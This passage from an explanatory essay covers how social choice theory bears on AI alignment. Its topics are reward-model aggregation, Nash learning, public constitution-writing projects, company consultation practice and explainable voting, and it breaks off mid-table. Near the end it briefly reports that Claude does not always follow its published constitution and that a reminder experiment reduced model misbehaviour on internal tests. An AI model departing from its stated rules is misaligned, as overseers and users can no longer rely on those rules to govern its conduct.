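Conitzer and colleagues proposed choosing the voting rule openly. A jury would rank the answers to each prompt, a stated rule would combine the rankings, and the reward model would learn from the combined ranking. Alternatively, a model could learn to predict how different kinds of people rate answers, and the developer could combine predicted ratings for a representative sample of the public. The first version needs more ratings per prompt, and the second relies on simulated opinions. Someone would still have to pick the rule, and that choice can change the result. In their example with 23 voters and three options, three well-known rules each produce a different winner.

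### When the reward model cannot express the result

The Borda theorem assumes that each answer's score can be set independently. A real reward model has to score answers that nobody has rated, so it computes scores from features of the text. Changing one answer's score therefore changes others too. *Linear social choice* studies the simplest version, in which each answer's reward is a weighted sum of its numerical features.

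Such a reward can produce only some rankings. In *Axiom Satisfiability of Linear Rewards in Alignment*, Nasipuri, Ray Chowdhury and Roy (2026) give the example of three answers that have values of 0, 1 and 2 on a single feature. A positive weight ranks the answers from highest value to lowest and a negative weight reverses that order, so the reward cannot produce the other four of the six possible rankings.

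Ge, Halpern and colleagues (2024) showed in *Axioms for AI Alignment from Human Feedback* that a linear reward model trained by minimising the Bradley–Terry loss can rank one answer below another even when every rater prefers the first. The same holds for a broad family of similar losses. No standard voting rule does this in an ordinary election, and neither does the Bradley–Terry loss when scores are unrestricted.

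Hollender and Kraiczy (2026), in *Enforcing Axioms for AI Alignment under Loss-Based Rules*, explain why with an example that needs only one rater. With numbers filled in, answer *a* has features (1, 0), *b* has (0, 0) and *c* has (−0.01, 0.01). The rater weights the features 0.5 and 1, which gives scores of 0.5, 0 and 0.005, so the order is *a*, *c*, *b*. If the reward's weights are limited to a total length of 1, the rater's own weights, rescaled, would still get every comparison right. But weights close to (1, 0) give a lower loss because they put *a* further ahead, even though they also put *c* below *b*. Answers *c* and *b* are so alike that ranking them wrongly adds little to the loss.

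With several raters, the weights can stay small without an imposed limit, because large score differences increase the training loss when raters disagree about which option should score higher. A more flexible reward function doesn't necessarily prevent the failure. Hollender and Kraiczy found the same failure for polynomials of any fixed degree and for small neural networks with one hidden layer.

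These are worst cases, built to show that a guarantee is missing, and unanimity among thousands of raters is rare. It is more common when the "voters" are a few written principles, such as helpfulness and harmlessness. In that case, which Hollender and Kraiczy consider, a less helpful and more toxic answer could earn the higher reward. Some evidence also comes from real ratings. Nasipuri and colleagues fitted linear rewards to a dataset that records each rater's choices. A method designed to respect unanimous and majority preferences violated 16.12% fewer of those preferences than the standard loss.

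Each known repair has a drawback. Ge and colleagues build the ranking from the top down. At each position they place the answer with the highest Copeland score among those that a linear reward can rank there without overruling a unanimous preference. The result matches the majority's ranking whenever a linear reward can express it. But the method replaces the ordinary training procedure and assumes that a linear reward could express every rater's own ranking. Hollender and Kraiczy keep the ordinary loss and balance the comparisons so that they cover all directions in the feature space equally. In an idealised setting, the reward then respects unanimous preferences, but it can still contradict the majority.

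### What comparisons cannot reveal

Suppose Ada prefers answer X to answer Y by 10 points of welfare, and Ben prefers Y to X by 1. If each picks their favourite, the result is a tie. If the strengths of their preferences were swapped, the data would be the same, but Y would be the better answer for the two of them together. Procaccia and colleagues proved that this problem remains even when people make random errors in their picks. With only two raters and two answers, no method can reliably recover the average reward, even from unlimited comparisons.

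The problem gets worse when each rater makes only one comparison, because a 50–50 split could mean that nobody cares or that two halves of the population disagree intensely. A developer who wants to avoid answers that half the public hates needs to distinguish these cases. According to Halpern and colleagues, two comparisons from each rater reveal the mix of rater types under mild assumptions, and a developer can then pursue any measure of social welfare. The time people take to answer also carries some information about how strongly they feel. Keeping track of who gave which rating therefore seems an easy improvement, although it gives raters less privacy.

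### Nash learning from human feedback

A reward model forces every group into a ranking, even when its majorities go in a circle. Nash learning from human feedback drops the reward. The developer trains a model to predict which of any two answers people would prefer, and then looks for a policy, meaning a way of choosing answers, that does as well as possible against its toughest opponent:

π* = the policy π that maximises the minimum, over all rivals π′, of P(π beats π′)

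The resulting policy wins at least half the time against every rival. In the five-rater example, it always gives A, which beats every alternative. In the committee's cycle, it picks each project a third of the time, and if someone lists the clinic twice, the copies share the clinic's third. For a single prompt, this is the voting method called maximal lotteries, which Germain Kreweras introduced and Peter Fishburn developed. With open-ended text, developers approximate this policy by training a model against earlier versions of itself.

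Nash learning also has the best possible worst-case guarantee on average welfare. Suppose each rater's welfare from an answer lies between 0 and 1, and η measures how reliably raters pick what is better for them. A method's worst-case ratio is the highest achievable average welfare divided by the average welfare the method delivers, in the case where it does worst. When η is large and each rater makes one comparison, no method can guarantee a ratio below about η/2. Nash learning achieves that, whereas RLHF without a penalty for drift has a worst-case ratio of at least about η and possibly as much as a multiple of η². These ratios describe extreme cases, so they are a weak guide to how the methods compare on ordinary prompts.

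Nash learning gives up compromise. Three of the five raters always get their favourite answer, and the other two always get the one they like least. When there is no overall winner, users may get different answers to the same question. Adding an exact copy of an answer cannot change the lottery, but adding a near-duplicate can, however similar it is. The method also no longer gives each answer a single score that an auditor could inspect.

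### Choosing by impact

Another proposal starts from how a model's decisions affect each person. *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* (Wojtowicz, Doshi-Velez and colleagues, 2026) assumes that each person's welfare is a weighted sum of an outcome's features. It summarises a model by its impact, which is how much more of each feature the model's decisions produce than coin tosses would.

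Suppose a model allocates kidneys to patients who, on average, have waited one year longer and gain two fewer years of life than patients chosen by coin toss. Its impact is then (1, −2). Someone who weights a year of waiting at 3 and a year of life at 1 values this impact at 3 × 1 − 1 × 2 = 1. Someone who weights both at 1 values it at −1 and would prefer coin tosses.

The set of impacts that a model can achieve is convex, meaning that any mixture of two achievable impacts is also achievable. Since each person's welfare is a simple sum, finding the best model is a linear optimisation problem, which computers solve easily. A designer can add conditions, such as requiring that nobody does worse than they would under coin tosses.

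With this approach, RLHF can also be described as letting a randomly drawn rater decide each question. Everyone's expected welfare is the same in both cases if people ask the deployed model the same kinds of question that raters saw and the model picks options with the probabilities it learned. This follows from the averaging step in the Borda proof, applied to features instead of single answers. Raters can therefore gain by exaggerating, since someone who would honestly pick an option 70% of the time has more influence by picking it every time. If raters always pick the option they prefer, nobody gains by lying.

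A designer can also aim for the lottery in which one randomly chosen person decides. A single model can reproduce the lottery's effects on welfare, at least approximately, and people then never gain by misreporting their preferences. Wojtowicz and colleagues used four sets of real choices to measure how much total welfare this approach loses compared with the model that maximises it.

| Decision | Welfare lost | Average majority margin | Held-out choices predicted correctly |
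|---|---|---|---|
| Kidney allocation | 15.7% | 0.66 | 87.8% |
| Language-model answers | 26.0% | 0.60 | 74.5% |
| Food distribution | 31.0% | 0.52 | 79.5% |
| Trolley problems | 41.8% | 0.41 | 60.1% |

The margin is the gap between the majority's share and the minority's, so 0.66 means a typical split of 83 to 17. The lottery's welfare loss is larger where people are more divided. In theory the loss has no limit, because a majority with weak preferences can outvote a few people with very strong ones. On these data the lottery also spread welfare more evenly than the other methods.

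The last column shows how well the fitted weights predicted choices not used to fit them. For trolley problems, in which people decide who dies in an unavoidable crash, the weights did little better than guessing, so that row deserves less confidence. The food data come from only 19 people.

For the language-model answers, the researchers also tried setting a minimum level of welfare for everyone. Some of the 2,387 raters did worse under RLHF, the lottery and the model that maximised total welfare than they would have under coin tosses. The minimum protected them, but average welfare fell as the minimum rose, and most of that decline came from accommodating a small number of people. In effect, the method gives extra weight to anyone who would otherwise fall below the minimum.

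All of this requires comparing welfare between people, which people's choices between options cannot justify on their own. The researchers fitted each person's weights to that person's own choices, so someone who answers consistently gets larger weights, and counts for more in the total, than someone who wavers. The person who wavers may care just as much but find the questions hard. The method also needs features that capture what people care about and a good forecast of the questions a model will face. Even then, someone has to set the floors and decide how much each person counts. In RLHF, the choice of raters already determines how much each person counts, usually without anyone writing it down.

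## Can public values be turned into rules that people can read?

When raters compare two AI answers, they leave no record of their reasons. Several research teams have therefore asked the public to state their values. The teams use a published procedure to combine these statements into a short set of rules, and they keep the original statements and votes so anyone can look up how much support each rule had. For the town committee, this would mean writing down a principle such as "help the residents who live furthest from a hospital" and noting which members backed it.

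When public values are written into rules for a model, the rules may misstate what people said, or the model may not follow the rules. Most research so far has dealt with the first problem.

### Collective Constitutional AI

In Constitutional AI, a training method from Anthropic, a language model does much of the work that human raters do in RLHF. Developers give the model a written principle, the model picks whichever of two answers fits it better, and those picks guide the training. The list of principles is called a constitution. In *Collective Constitutional AI*, Huang, Liao and colleagues (2024) had members of the public write one. Anthropic ran the project with the Collective Intelligence Project, which calls such consultations "alignment assemblies".

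The researchers recruited 1,002 US adults, chosen to match the population by age, gender, income and geography. Participants used Polis, a website where people vote on one another's short statements. They submitted 1,127 statements and cast 38,252 votes. Moderators removed duplicates, nonsense and requests that could not be implemented through a constitution, which left 275 statements.

Software then sorted the participants into groups with similar voting patterns and found two. Each statement's score was the product of its support in the groups:

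score = (share of group 1 that agrees) × (share of group 2 that agrees)

If everyone in one group but only half of the other supports a statement, it scores 0.5, even if the first group is much larger. This scoring method is a form of bridging, which ranks content by its approval among people who usually disagree. Community Notes, the fact-checking system on X, uses a related idea. The score also depends on how many groups the software finds. Support of 90% in every group gives 0.81 with two groups but 0.66 with four.

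The researchers counted 95 distinct ideas in Anthropic's existing constitution and kept the same number of statements from the top of the public list. The length of the company's document therefore determined how much agreement a public statement needed, and the cutoff was 0.723. Three people then merged similar statements by hand and reworded each as an instruction. For example, "AI should be respectful" became "Choose the response that is most respectful".

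Huang and colleagues trained one model on the public constitution and another on Anthropic's, keeping everything else the same. The two constitutions shared about half their concepts, but the public one emphasized objectivity and accessibility more. The public model showed less social bias in all nine categories of a standard test. The two models did equally well on language and mathematics, and human raters found them about equally helpful. When asked whether the moon landing was faked, the public model explained the evidence and the other refused to answer.

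This experiment resembles patching, since the researchers replaced one part of the process and held the rest fixed. It is fairly good evidence that the constitution as a whole changed the model's behaviour, although some of the differences could be chance because there was only one model per constitution. It does not show which principle caused which change. Huang and colleagues had no direct measure of whether the model followed each principle, and they left the model to settle conflicts between principles. Anthropic later added one principle from this research, on respect for disability rights, to the constitution for its Claude 3 models.

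### The moral graph

Statements in the Polis exercise included "The AI should be fun" and "The AI should always do the right thing". It's hard to know what someone who votes for the second wants. In *What are human values, and how do we align AI to them?*, Klingefjord, Lowe and Edelman (2024) tried to get more specific answers by interviewing people about particular situations.

In one study, researchers recruited 500 people, representative of the US by age, sex and political affiliation. Each chose one of three questions that a user might ask a chatbot, such as a Christian girl's request for advice about an abortion. GPT-4 then asked the participant what the chatbot should consider. If the participant replied with a slogan, GPT-4 might ask about a choice from their own life and what they had paid attention to when making it. It then summarised the interview on a "values card", which the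 participant could edit. One consideration from these interviews was whether the chatbot could encourage the girl to make her own choice without imposing any other agenda.

Next, GPT-4 wrote short stories in which someone moved from one participant's value to another's. Participants said whether the person had become wiser. If most said yes, the researchers drew an arrow from the old value to the new one and labelled it with the kind of situation it applied to. The resulting "moral graph" had 85 values and 100 arrows. The researchers found the winning values with PageRank, a method originally developed to rank web pages. A value scores well if people judge it wiser than other values, especially ones that also score well.

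This lets relevant experience count without anyone choosing experts in advance. Among participants who said they had had or considered an abortion, the most common value was "Informed Autonomy". It rose to the top of the PageRank ranking as more people took part, but fell slightly in a simple vote count. This is encouraging, but it's a single example. In the follow-up survey, 89% of participants thought their own value had ended up in a fair position.

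The graph contained only one small cycle, and the researchers ignored its arrows. Condorcet's example might lead us to expect more cycles on a subject as divisive as abortion, but the procedure probably prevented some, because GPT-4 chose which pairs of values to compare and wrote each story to make the change look like a gain in wisdom. Klingefjord and colleagues acknowledge that a convincing story could sway people. Researchers could test this by writing equally persuasive stories in both directions and checking whether people still agreed on one direction. The paper describes how developers could train a model on a moral graph but does not report such a model.

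### Generative social choice

When the public is divided, there may be no single statement that suits everyone. In *Generative Social Choice*, Fish, Gölz and colleagues (2023) instead looked for a small set of statements that represent opinions in proportion to their support. They asked 100 US residents to describe their views on abortion policy and condensed the replies into five statements, each meant to represent 20 people.

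Their fairness standard applies to every group large enough to deserve a statement, which here means at least 20 people. If everyone in such a group would rate some possible statement "excellent" or better, the set of statements fails unless at least one of them gets a statement they rate that highly. The same test applies to every other rating.

The procedure chooses 20 people and a statement so that the lowest rating any of the 20 gives it is as high as possible. It assigns them that statement, then repeats the process with the other 80. This meets the standard. The 20 people who could have had an "excellent" statement are all still available at the start of the first round in which any of them is assigned a statement, so the procedure could choose their "excellent" statement in that round. If it chooses another, everyone assigned that statement must rate it "excellent" or better, including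 at least one of the 20.

This proof assumes that a language model can predict anyone's rating of any statement and can write the best possible statement for any group. GPT-4o does neither perfectly. When the researchers hid one rating from each participant, GPT-4o's predictions of the hidden ratings were off by an average of 0.93 points on a seven-point scale. It put 86.7% of pairs of ratings in the right order. It was also poor at working out which people could agree on a statement, so the researchers used clustering software to group people and GPT-4o to write the statements.

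Even so, 84 of 100 residents in a fresh sample said that the statement assigned to them captured their view "excellently" or "exceptionally". The researchers did not train a model on the statements. A follow-up, *Generative Social Choice: The Next Generation* (2025), uses an approximate form of the guarantee, under which a group has a complaint only if its members fall short by more than a set margin.

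The method could in theory work for a whole country. If people's opinions have enough structure, the language model needs to process only a random sample of them, whose size does not depend on the population. Without such structure, the number of calls to the model can grow exponentially.

### Chain of alignment

People often agree on goals but disagree about how to reach them. For example, someone who wants a chatbot to help a user survive a health crisis may still pick the more dangerous answer because they know little medicine. In *Chain of Alignment*, Konya, Ovadya and colleagues (2024) therefore asked the public to set objectives and experts to write the rules for meeting them.

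The project covered three kinds of question about mental health. About 300 members of the US public discussed what they wanted from a chatbot, and GPT-4 drafted objectives from statements that different parts of the population supported. Seven mental health experts revised the drafts, and about 300 members of the public voted on them. An objective needed more than 75% support overall and more than 66% in every segment. Support for the final sets ranged from 96% to 98% overall, with a margin of error of 2 points, and was at least 92% in every segment.

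GPT-4 and the experts then produced between 9 and 27 rules for each kind of question. A rule's weight was the share of experts who thought it would help an objective minus the share who thought it would hurt, averaged over the objectives. Another language model, GPT-4o, graded answers on each rule from −1 (breaks the rule) to 1 (follows it), and the overall score was the weighted average of those grades. For example, if there are only two rules, an answer that follows the one with weight 0.6 and breaks the one with weight 0.2 scores (0.6 − 0.2) / 0.8 = 0.5.

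These scores correlated at 0.841 with experts' ratings of how well 65 answers served the objectives. The researchers built the measure so that developers could use it in training, but they did not train a model with it.

The 96% figure applies only to the objectives. Nobody asked the public about the rules, and the experts agreed much less on them, with an average weight of 0.35. An earlier project that asked the public about a complete mental health policy got 76% support. Konya and colleagues suspect that separating values from predictions explains the improvement. That seems plausible, but the separation may also have moved much of the disagreement to a stage where seven people decide.

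### The Habermas Machine and Habermolt

The Habermas Machine, which Tessler and colleagues at Google DeepMind described in 2024, helps a group write one statement together. Members first write their opinions on a question. A language model drafts several possible group statements, and a second model predicts how each member would rank them. The machine then chooses a draft by applying the Schulze method to these rankings. This voting rule picks the option that beats every other in head-to-head majority votes, if there is one, and otherwise compares the strength of chains of head-to-head wins. Members then criticise the chosen draft, and the machine revises it.

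*The Almost Intelligent Revolution* (2026) reports that the experiments involved 5,734 UK residents and that group members' views moved closer together with the machine than without it. *Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* (2026) reports that slightly more than 56% of participants preferred the machine's statements to those of human mediators, and that the statements incorporated dissenting views. That advantage is modest, but a machine can serve many more groups than a human mediator can. DeepMind trained the machine to write statements that people would endorse, but did not use those statements as rules for a chatbot.

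Tessler and colleagues found similar results in a virtual citizens' assembly, but independent replications are hard to find. A separate study found that people, especially those sceptical of AI, were less willing to join a discussion if AI ran it. That study did not test the quality of the AI's work, so the method could work well for those who take part and still discourage many others from joining.

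Philosophical critics question the machine's aim. Volpe argues that Jürgen Habermas, the philosopher it is named after, never held that discussion should be steered towards consensus. Palomo Hernández adds that choosing what to optimise already assumes a view of what discussion is for. *Can AI mediation improve democratic deliberation?* (2026), written by several of the machine's developers, describes a "trilemma" in which existing methods struggle to combine equal influence, mass participation and careful thought, and suggests that AI mediation might help. That is a reason to try AI mediation, but it doesn't answer Volpe, since a group can think carefully and still disagree.

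People who use the Habermas Machine still have to read, write and return to the discussion. *Habermolt* (Low, Duys and colleagues, 2026) sends AI agents in their place. An agent interviews its user and stores a description of their views. It can then join discussions on its own, write an opinion, propose a group statement and rank everyone's proposals. The Schulze method picks the winning statement from these rankings and updates the result as agents join or users make changes.

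The agents tended to write similar opinions. In one discussion, 36 of the 54 opinions that agents wrote without first interviewing their users about the topic began with the same phrase. Such opinions had an average similarity score of 0.745, compared with 0.649 for opinions written after an interview. There were only 33 of the latter, and the users may have differed in other ways, but we would expect this pattern if agents fill gaps in their knowledge with the language model's defaults.

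Users could correct anything their agents wrote, but only 8 of 91 ever revised an opinion. The rest may have been satisfied or may never have looked. Since the platform provides no way to know which, the right to correct an agent gives little assurance that it represents its user well.

### Checking what the language model writes

Almost all of these methods rely on a language model to write or merge statements. A small change in the model's wording could change what thousands of people appear to have said.

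| Process | What a language model wrote | Who checked it |
|---|---|---|
| Collective Constitutional AI | None of the merged rules, which researchers wrote by hand | Researchers, who also published the votes |
| Moral graph | Values cards and stories | Each participant checked their own card |
| Generative social choice | The five statements | A second sample of the public |
| Chain of alignment | Draft objectives and some draft rules | Experts, and the public for the objectives |
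| Habermas Machine | The group statements | The group's members |
| Habermolt | Opinions, proposals and rankings | Users, if they chose to |

The best of these checks is to show people the finished text and ask whether they accept it, as Fish et al. and Konya et al. did. This can catch a statement that misrepresents people, but it can't reveal a better one that the model never wrote. People may also accept a mild summary that leaves out what they cared about most.

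A stricter test would give the same replies to several language models and compare the rules they produce. If the rules differ in substance, the choice of model is influencing the outcome. Low and colleagues provide some reason for concern. They asked two language models to judge whether a statement written to be specific represented users better than a standard summary did. One model preferred the specific statement in 26% of clear verdicts and the other in 87%, so the answer depended heavily on which model did the judging.

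Merging by hand has the same weakness on a smaller scale. Huang and colleagues published their data and examples of their edits, so a critic can redo the work and see whether the constitution changes. An equivalent record for a language model would include its exact version, its instructions and the drafts it rejected.

### What companies have changed

OpenAI publishes the intended rules for its models in its Model Spec. In February 2025, OpenAI's *Sharing the latest Model Spec* mentioned pilot studies with about 1,000 people. That August, OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (2025) described another exercise of about the same size, with participants living in 19 countries. Participants ranked four answers to each of several sensitive prompts and explained their choices, without reading the Model Spec. An AI model ranked the same answers according to the Spec.

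The two sets of rankings agreed about 80% of the time. Disagreements clustered in political content, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of pseudoscience and conspiracy theories. The 80% figure is hard to interpret because the AI model had already learned from human preferences, so it may have agreed with people for reasons unrelated to the Spec.

OpenAI's researchers and an AI model turned the disagreements into proposed amendments. Staff adopted some, postponed others and rejected the rest for reasons of principle or practicality. LLMBase's *OpenAI Collective Alignment Model Spec Update* (2025) lists the political content guidelines among those that changed. OpenAI released the data but did not show participants the final wording, so nobody knows whether they would recognise it as what they had asked for. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (March 2026) confirms that employees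 from across the company approve the final text.

Anthropic published an 84-page constitution for its Claude models in January 2026. More than a dozen outsiders reviewed it, including a California judge and a Vatican official, according to Harvard Gazette's *One effort to safeguard humanity* (2026). One of them, the law professor Jonathan Zittrain, noted that Anthropic openly says the document does not come from the governed. The company has since held discussions with people from more than 15 religious and cross-cultural groups. Anthropic's *Widening the conversation on frontier AI* says the discussions might inform the constitution but reports no change to it so far. One discussion prompted an experiment in which Claude could call up a reminder of its ethical commitments during a task, and this reduced misbehaviour on several internal tests.

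Publishing a long document doesn't guarantee that the public can use it. In the University of Oxford's *Professor Yuval Shany discusses Claude's new constitution in latest article*, the legal scholar Yuval Shany argues that if Anthropic thought its constitution was too difficult for the public, it should have written a more accessible version.

A model may also fail to follow a rule that people can read. *C3AI* (2025) noted that earlier work had not tested how closely a model follows each principle in its constitution. OpenAI has since released a set of tests that covers as much of the Model Spec as possible with a few examples. In September 2026, Neerav Kingsland of the Anthropic Institute, Anthropic's internal think tank, acknowledged that Claude does not always follow its constitution.

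### Who takes part, and what they know

When 1,000 people are surveyed to represent a country, who is missing matters more than the sample's size. A random sample that large measures an evenly split opinion to within about 3 percentage points. Huang and colleagues excluded people unfamiliar with generative AI, after a pilot without that filter produced poor data. OpenAI required participants to read English. Both choices made the answers more usable but the samples less representative, and neither sample represents the world's population.

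Participants also know little about how a rule will work in practice. Chain of alignment deals with this by leaving predictions to experts, and the moral graph by giving more weight to values that others judge wiser. *Earning a Social License for Transformative AI* (Frazier, 2026) instead proposes that a council of 100 randomly chosen US citizens study AI for three months before choosing constitutions for AI models. Members would be better informed, but experts from government and industry would write the course and could use it to shape the result.

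Vagueness is harder to avoid because more people can agree on a vague statement. Low and colleagues compared ten ways of producing a group statement and found that none was best at both representing people and giving policymakers something to act on. Habermolt's own method represented users best, but the two AI judges rated its statements only 2.2 and 1.5 out of 5 for how actionable they were. A group can get more specific rules by accepting less agreement, or by letting rules vary with the situation, as the moral graph does.

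*Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026) objects that Collective Constitutional AI is a kind of majority rule. The scoring formula partly answers this by requiring support in both groups, but it protects only minorities that the software detects as groups. If a principle harms 5% of people, spread evenly across both groups, and everyone else supports it, it scores 0.95 × 0.95 = 0.90 and passes easily. Generative social choice has a proven guarantee for minorities, but only if they are large enough to deserve a statement and the language model's predictions are accurate.

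### How much power the public gained

The Democracy Levels framework, which Aviv Ovadya and colleagues proposed in 2024, ranks decision-making by how much power an authority, such as a company, hands over to a democratic process. At the bottom, the authority decides alone. Further up, the public advises, and above that it makes binding decisions. Near the top, the public also controls which questions come up.

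By this standard, the company programmes are advisory. OpenAI chose the prompts, interpreted the replies and decided which amendments to accept. Anthropic chose whom to consult and did not commit to acting on what they said. Collective Constitutional AI went somewhat further, because public votes largely determined the principles of an actual model. But that model was an experiment, and the researchers set the limits on its constitution. The other methods transferred no power over a deployed model, however well they represented people.

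A company has good reasons to keep a veto. OpenAI's reviewers considered whether looser rules might enable mass manipulation, which participants judging one answer at a time had little reason to think about. A company is also responsible for the harm its models do. But the veto also lets it reject a popular rule for being expensive. Austin (2026), in *AI Governance Is Being Decided Now*, complains that a few executives and officials make such decisions without political accountability, and better surveys would not make them accountable.

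Frazier's council would have more power. It would select three constitutions, and an AI company would have to use one of them to win federal contracts. Companies could still refuse and sell to other customers. They could also submit constitutions for the council to consider, and so could members of the public who gathered 100,000 signatures. Landemore (2026), in *Let The People Set The Pace Of Frontier AI*, wants a citizens' assembly that represents all of humanity and is independent of AI companies and national governments. It could set its own agenda, but it would still need a way to make companies comply.

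## Can a vote's outcome be explained to the people who cast it?

When people vote on a rule for an AI model or on a clinic, the losers may want to know why they lost. The usual answer is to publish the voting rule and the counts. Suppose the town committee uses the Borda rule, which gives a project one point each time a member ranks it above another project. The committee splits like the five raters in the RLHF example: Ada, Ben and Carla put the clinic first and the library last, while Dev and Emil put the bridge first and the clinic last. The bridge wins with 7 points to the clinic's 6 and the library's 2. Ada can check the sum in a minute, but she may still want to know why the committee turned down a project that three of its five members liked best.

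Contet, Grandi and Mengin (2025), in *Explaining Tournament Solutions with Minimal Supports*, object that full counts contain more information than anyone needs, add no insight into the result and, under the more complicated rules, are useful only to experts. Their follow-up, *Characterizing Necessary Losers to Explain Tournaments Solutions* (2026), cites social science studies that distinguish making the whole process public from giving people the reasons for a decision, and in which making everything public was not enough to earn trust.

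Someone could explain the bridge's win to Ada in two ways. They could defend the bridge as a good choice, since nobody ranked it last, or they could point to what in the ballots made it win. For instance, if Dev had ranked the clinic second instead of last, it would have tied with the bridge. Suryanarayana, Sarne and Kraus (2022) surveyed the field in *Explainability in Mechanism Design* and found that researchers who study voting and similar procedures mostly work on defending outcomes, while researchers who study AI models mostly work on how a model reached its output. Anyone can look up a voting rule, but the same votes may have several defensible winners.

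A correct defence of an outcome can still fail to persuade people. In one of the survey's examples, three housemates share a flat that costs $3. Each values a different room at $3 and the other two at nothing. Suppose the first housemate pays all the rent and the others live there free. This passes a standard test of fairness because nobody envies anybody else. Even the first housemate would gain nothing by moving to a free room that is worth nothing to her. Yet most people would call the arrangement unfair.

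### Deriving a winner from principles

In 2016 Olivier Cailloux and Ulle Endriss proposed defending a vote's winner with a chain of axioms, principles a voting rule should obey. *Explainable Voting* (Peters, Procaccia and colleagues, 2020) gives an example with three voters. Suppose Ada and Ben rank the clinic first, the bridge second and the library third, and Carla ranks them in the opposite order.

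1. If Ada voted alone, the clinic should win, because every voter ranks it first.
2. If only Ben and Carla voted, all three projects should tie, because their rankings cancel out.
3. If two separate groups have a winner in common, that winner should also win when the groups vote together. The clinic wins in the first group and ties for first in the second, so it should win overall.

Cailloux and Endriss proved that six axioms are enough to derive the Borda winner from any set of ballots, without referring to points. They relied on a 1974 theorem that Borda is the only rule satisfying all six.

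Boixel and Endriss (2020), in *Automated Justification of Collective Decisions via Constraint Solving*, extended the idea to any list of axioms and wrote an algorithm that searches for a justification. Under the definition in Endriss (2022), *Explainability in Social Choice*, a justification must name its axioms and the particular uses it makes of them. Every voting rule that respects those uses must elect the winner, and no smaller set of uses may guarantee this. At least one voting rule must also satisfy all the named axioms, so that a justification can't rest on axioms that contradict each other.

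Even so, two valid justifications can support different winners. In the five-member vote, the clinic beats each of the other projects 3–2, so the principle that such an option should win justifies the clinic in one step, while the six Borda axioms justify the bridge. Each set of principles is consistent, but no rule satisfies both. Someone who picks the axioms after seeing the ballots can therefore pick the winner. Contet and colleagues make the related objection that a good reason for a decision need not describe how anyone reached it.

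In a partial answer from Peters and colleagues, a group commits to certain axioms before the vote and uses the derivation afterwards to prove that it followed them. This seems the best use of the method, because the group can't choose axioms to suit a result. The group still has to agree on the axioms, and Arrow's theorem rules out some attractive combinations.

These derivations work well for large electorates because their length depends on the number of options. One for the 2009 mayoral election in Burlington, Vermont, with more than 3,000 voters, is barely longer than one for eight voters. But even the eight-voter derivation is hard to follow. Readers have to imagine 16 copies of each voter, then accept that two electorates with the same head-to-head results should have the same winner. Anyone who thinks first choices deserve extra weight would reject that second step.

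Adding options causes more trouble. Peters and colleagues proved that Borda explanations built from these axioms grow roughly in line with the number of pairs of options, and that for almost all large random sets of ballots, no much shorter explanation exists. With 300 options, there are 44,850 pairs. One food charity's system uses the Borda rule to choose which of hundreds of organisations will receive a donation, and Peters and colleagues accept that their method is useless in that case. Explanations for simpler rules, such as counting first choices, grow only in line with the number of options. A group may therefore have to choose between a rule that uses more of the information on people's ballots and one that it can explain briefly.

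### How much of the vote settles the result

Contet and colleagues ask how much of the data someone needs to be sure of the winner. A minimal support is a set of head-to-head results that guarantees the winner whatever the other results are, but no longer does so if any result is removed from the set.

Suppose the town has five projects and uses the Copeland rule, which elects the project that wins the most head-to-head majority votes. There are ten such contests. Four of the results are enough to explain a victory for the clinic:

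- The clinic beat the bridge.
- The clinic beat the library.
- The clinic beat the swimming pool.
- The bridge beat the park.

The clinic has at least three wins. Every other project has lost at least once, so none can have more than three. The clinic is therefore a winner, perhaps tied with another project, whatever the other six results are, even if the park beat the clinic in one of them.

With five projects, the smallest support under the Copeland rule always contains between four and eight majority results, however many people vote. It needs all eight when every project wins two contests. This count doesn't include the work of checking the majority results themselves. In a town of 1,001 voters, anyone who doubts that the clinic beat the bridge would still have to confirm 501 ballots.

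The Borda rule uses the size of each victory, so its supports must count individual comparisons, each being one voter's preference between two options. The table assumes five options, 1,000 voters and, for the Copeland rule, no tied contests.

| Rule | What the support counts | Total available | Needed to explain a winner | Most needed to explain a loser |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copeland | Majority results | 10 | 4 to 8 | 5 |
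| Borda | Individual comparisons | 10,000 | 3,200 to 8,000 | 4,001 |
| Weighted uncovered set | Individual comparisons | 10,000 | 1,003 to 4,004 | 3,501 |

A short explanation can cover thousands of comparisons. Suppose 800 of the 1,000 voters prefer the clinic to the bridge, and the clinic beats the library and the other two rivals by the same margin. The clinic then has at least 3,200 points. Each rival could have earned at most 4,000 points and has lost 800 of them to the clinic, so it can't have more than 3,200. A voter could follow this argument easily, but an auditor confirming it would have to check 3,200 comparisons, and twice as many if the number of voters doubled.

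Short explanations are harder to find for the weighted uncovered set, a rule that rejects an option if some rival does at least as well as it does against every option. To show that the clinic survives, an explanation has to connect it to each rival, either by a direct majority or through an intermediate project. One project can link the clinic to several rivals, so a short explanation uses few intermediate projects. Choosing them is a version of set cover, a well-known hard problem. Contet and colleagues proved that deciding whether a support of a given size exists is NP-complete. For the other five rules they studied, a computer can find a smallest support efficiently.

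A minimal support comes closer than a list of axioms to showing what produced the result, because it uses the group's actual rule and ballots. But one election can have an enormous number of minimal supports, and choosing which to publish is a matter of taste. Contet and colleagues prefer those that mention the winner's victories more than its rivals' defeats. A support shows only what was enough for the victory. Finding what would have changed the result requires a search for the smallest set of votes that could reverse it, as in the example of Dev's ballot. This search is closer to patching a neural network. *Abductive and Contrastive Explanations* (2024), by the same researchers, applied both approaches to rules such as Borda.

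The 2026 follow-up considers how to explain the outcome to people whose option lost. Suppose the library lost three of its four contests under the Copeland rule. The five projects share ten victories, so at least one project must have two or more. The library has at most one, so it can't have won. This proof uses three results, fewer than any explanation of the winner, and doesn't depend on knowing which project won. It may not satisfy the library's supporters.

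### Price systems for committees

When a vote selects several options at once, such as ten projects for a city or a handful of reviews for a website, it is not obvious whose preferences the selection represents. Boehmer, Kreisel and Peters (2026) use imaginary money to explain this in *Explanation Systems for Approval-Based Multiwinner Voting*. Voters approve as many options as they like. Each selected option costs one unit, and only voters who approve it can pay for it.

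A price system gives each voter a budget, a payment for each selected option and a residual, which is the unspent part of the budget. The budget represents the voter's influence, the payments represent how they used it, and the residual represents influence they couldn't use. If the residuals of a rejected option's supporters add up to more than one unit, they could have bought it, so the price system doesn't explain why it lost. Equal budgets are a sign of proportional representation.

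Suppose Ada approves only the clinic, Ben approves the clinic and the bridge, and Carla approves only the bridge. The town can fund only one project and picks the bridge. Two price systems with equal budgets fit this result.

| | Ada | Ben | Carla |
|---|---|---|---|
| System 1: budget | 2/3 | 2/3 | 2/3 |
| Paid for the bridge | 0 | 2/3 | 1/3 |
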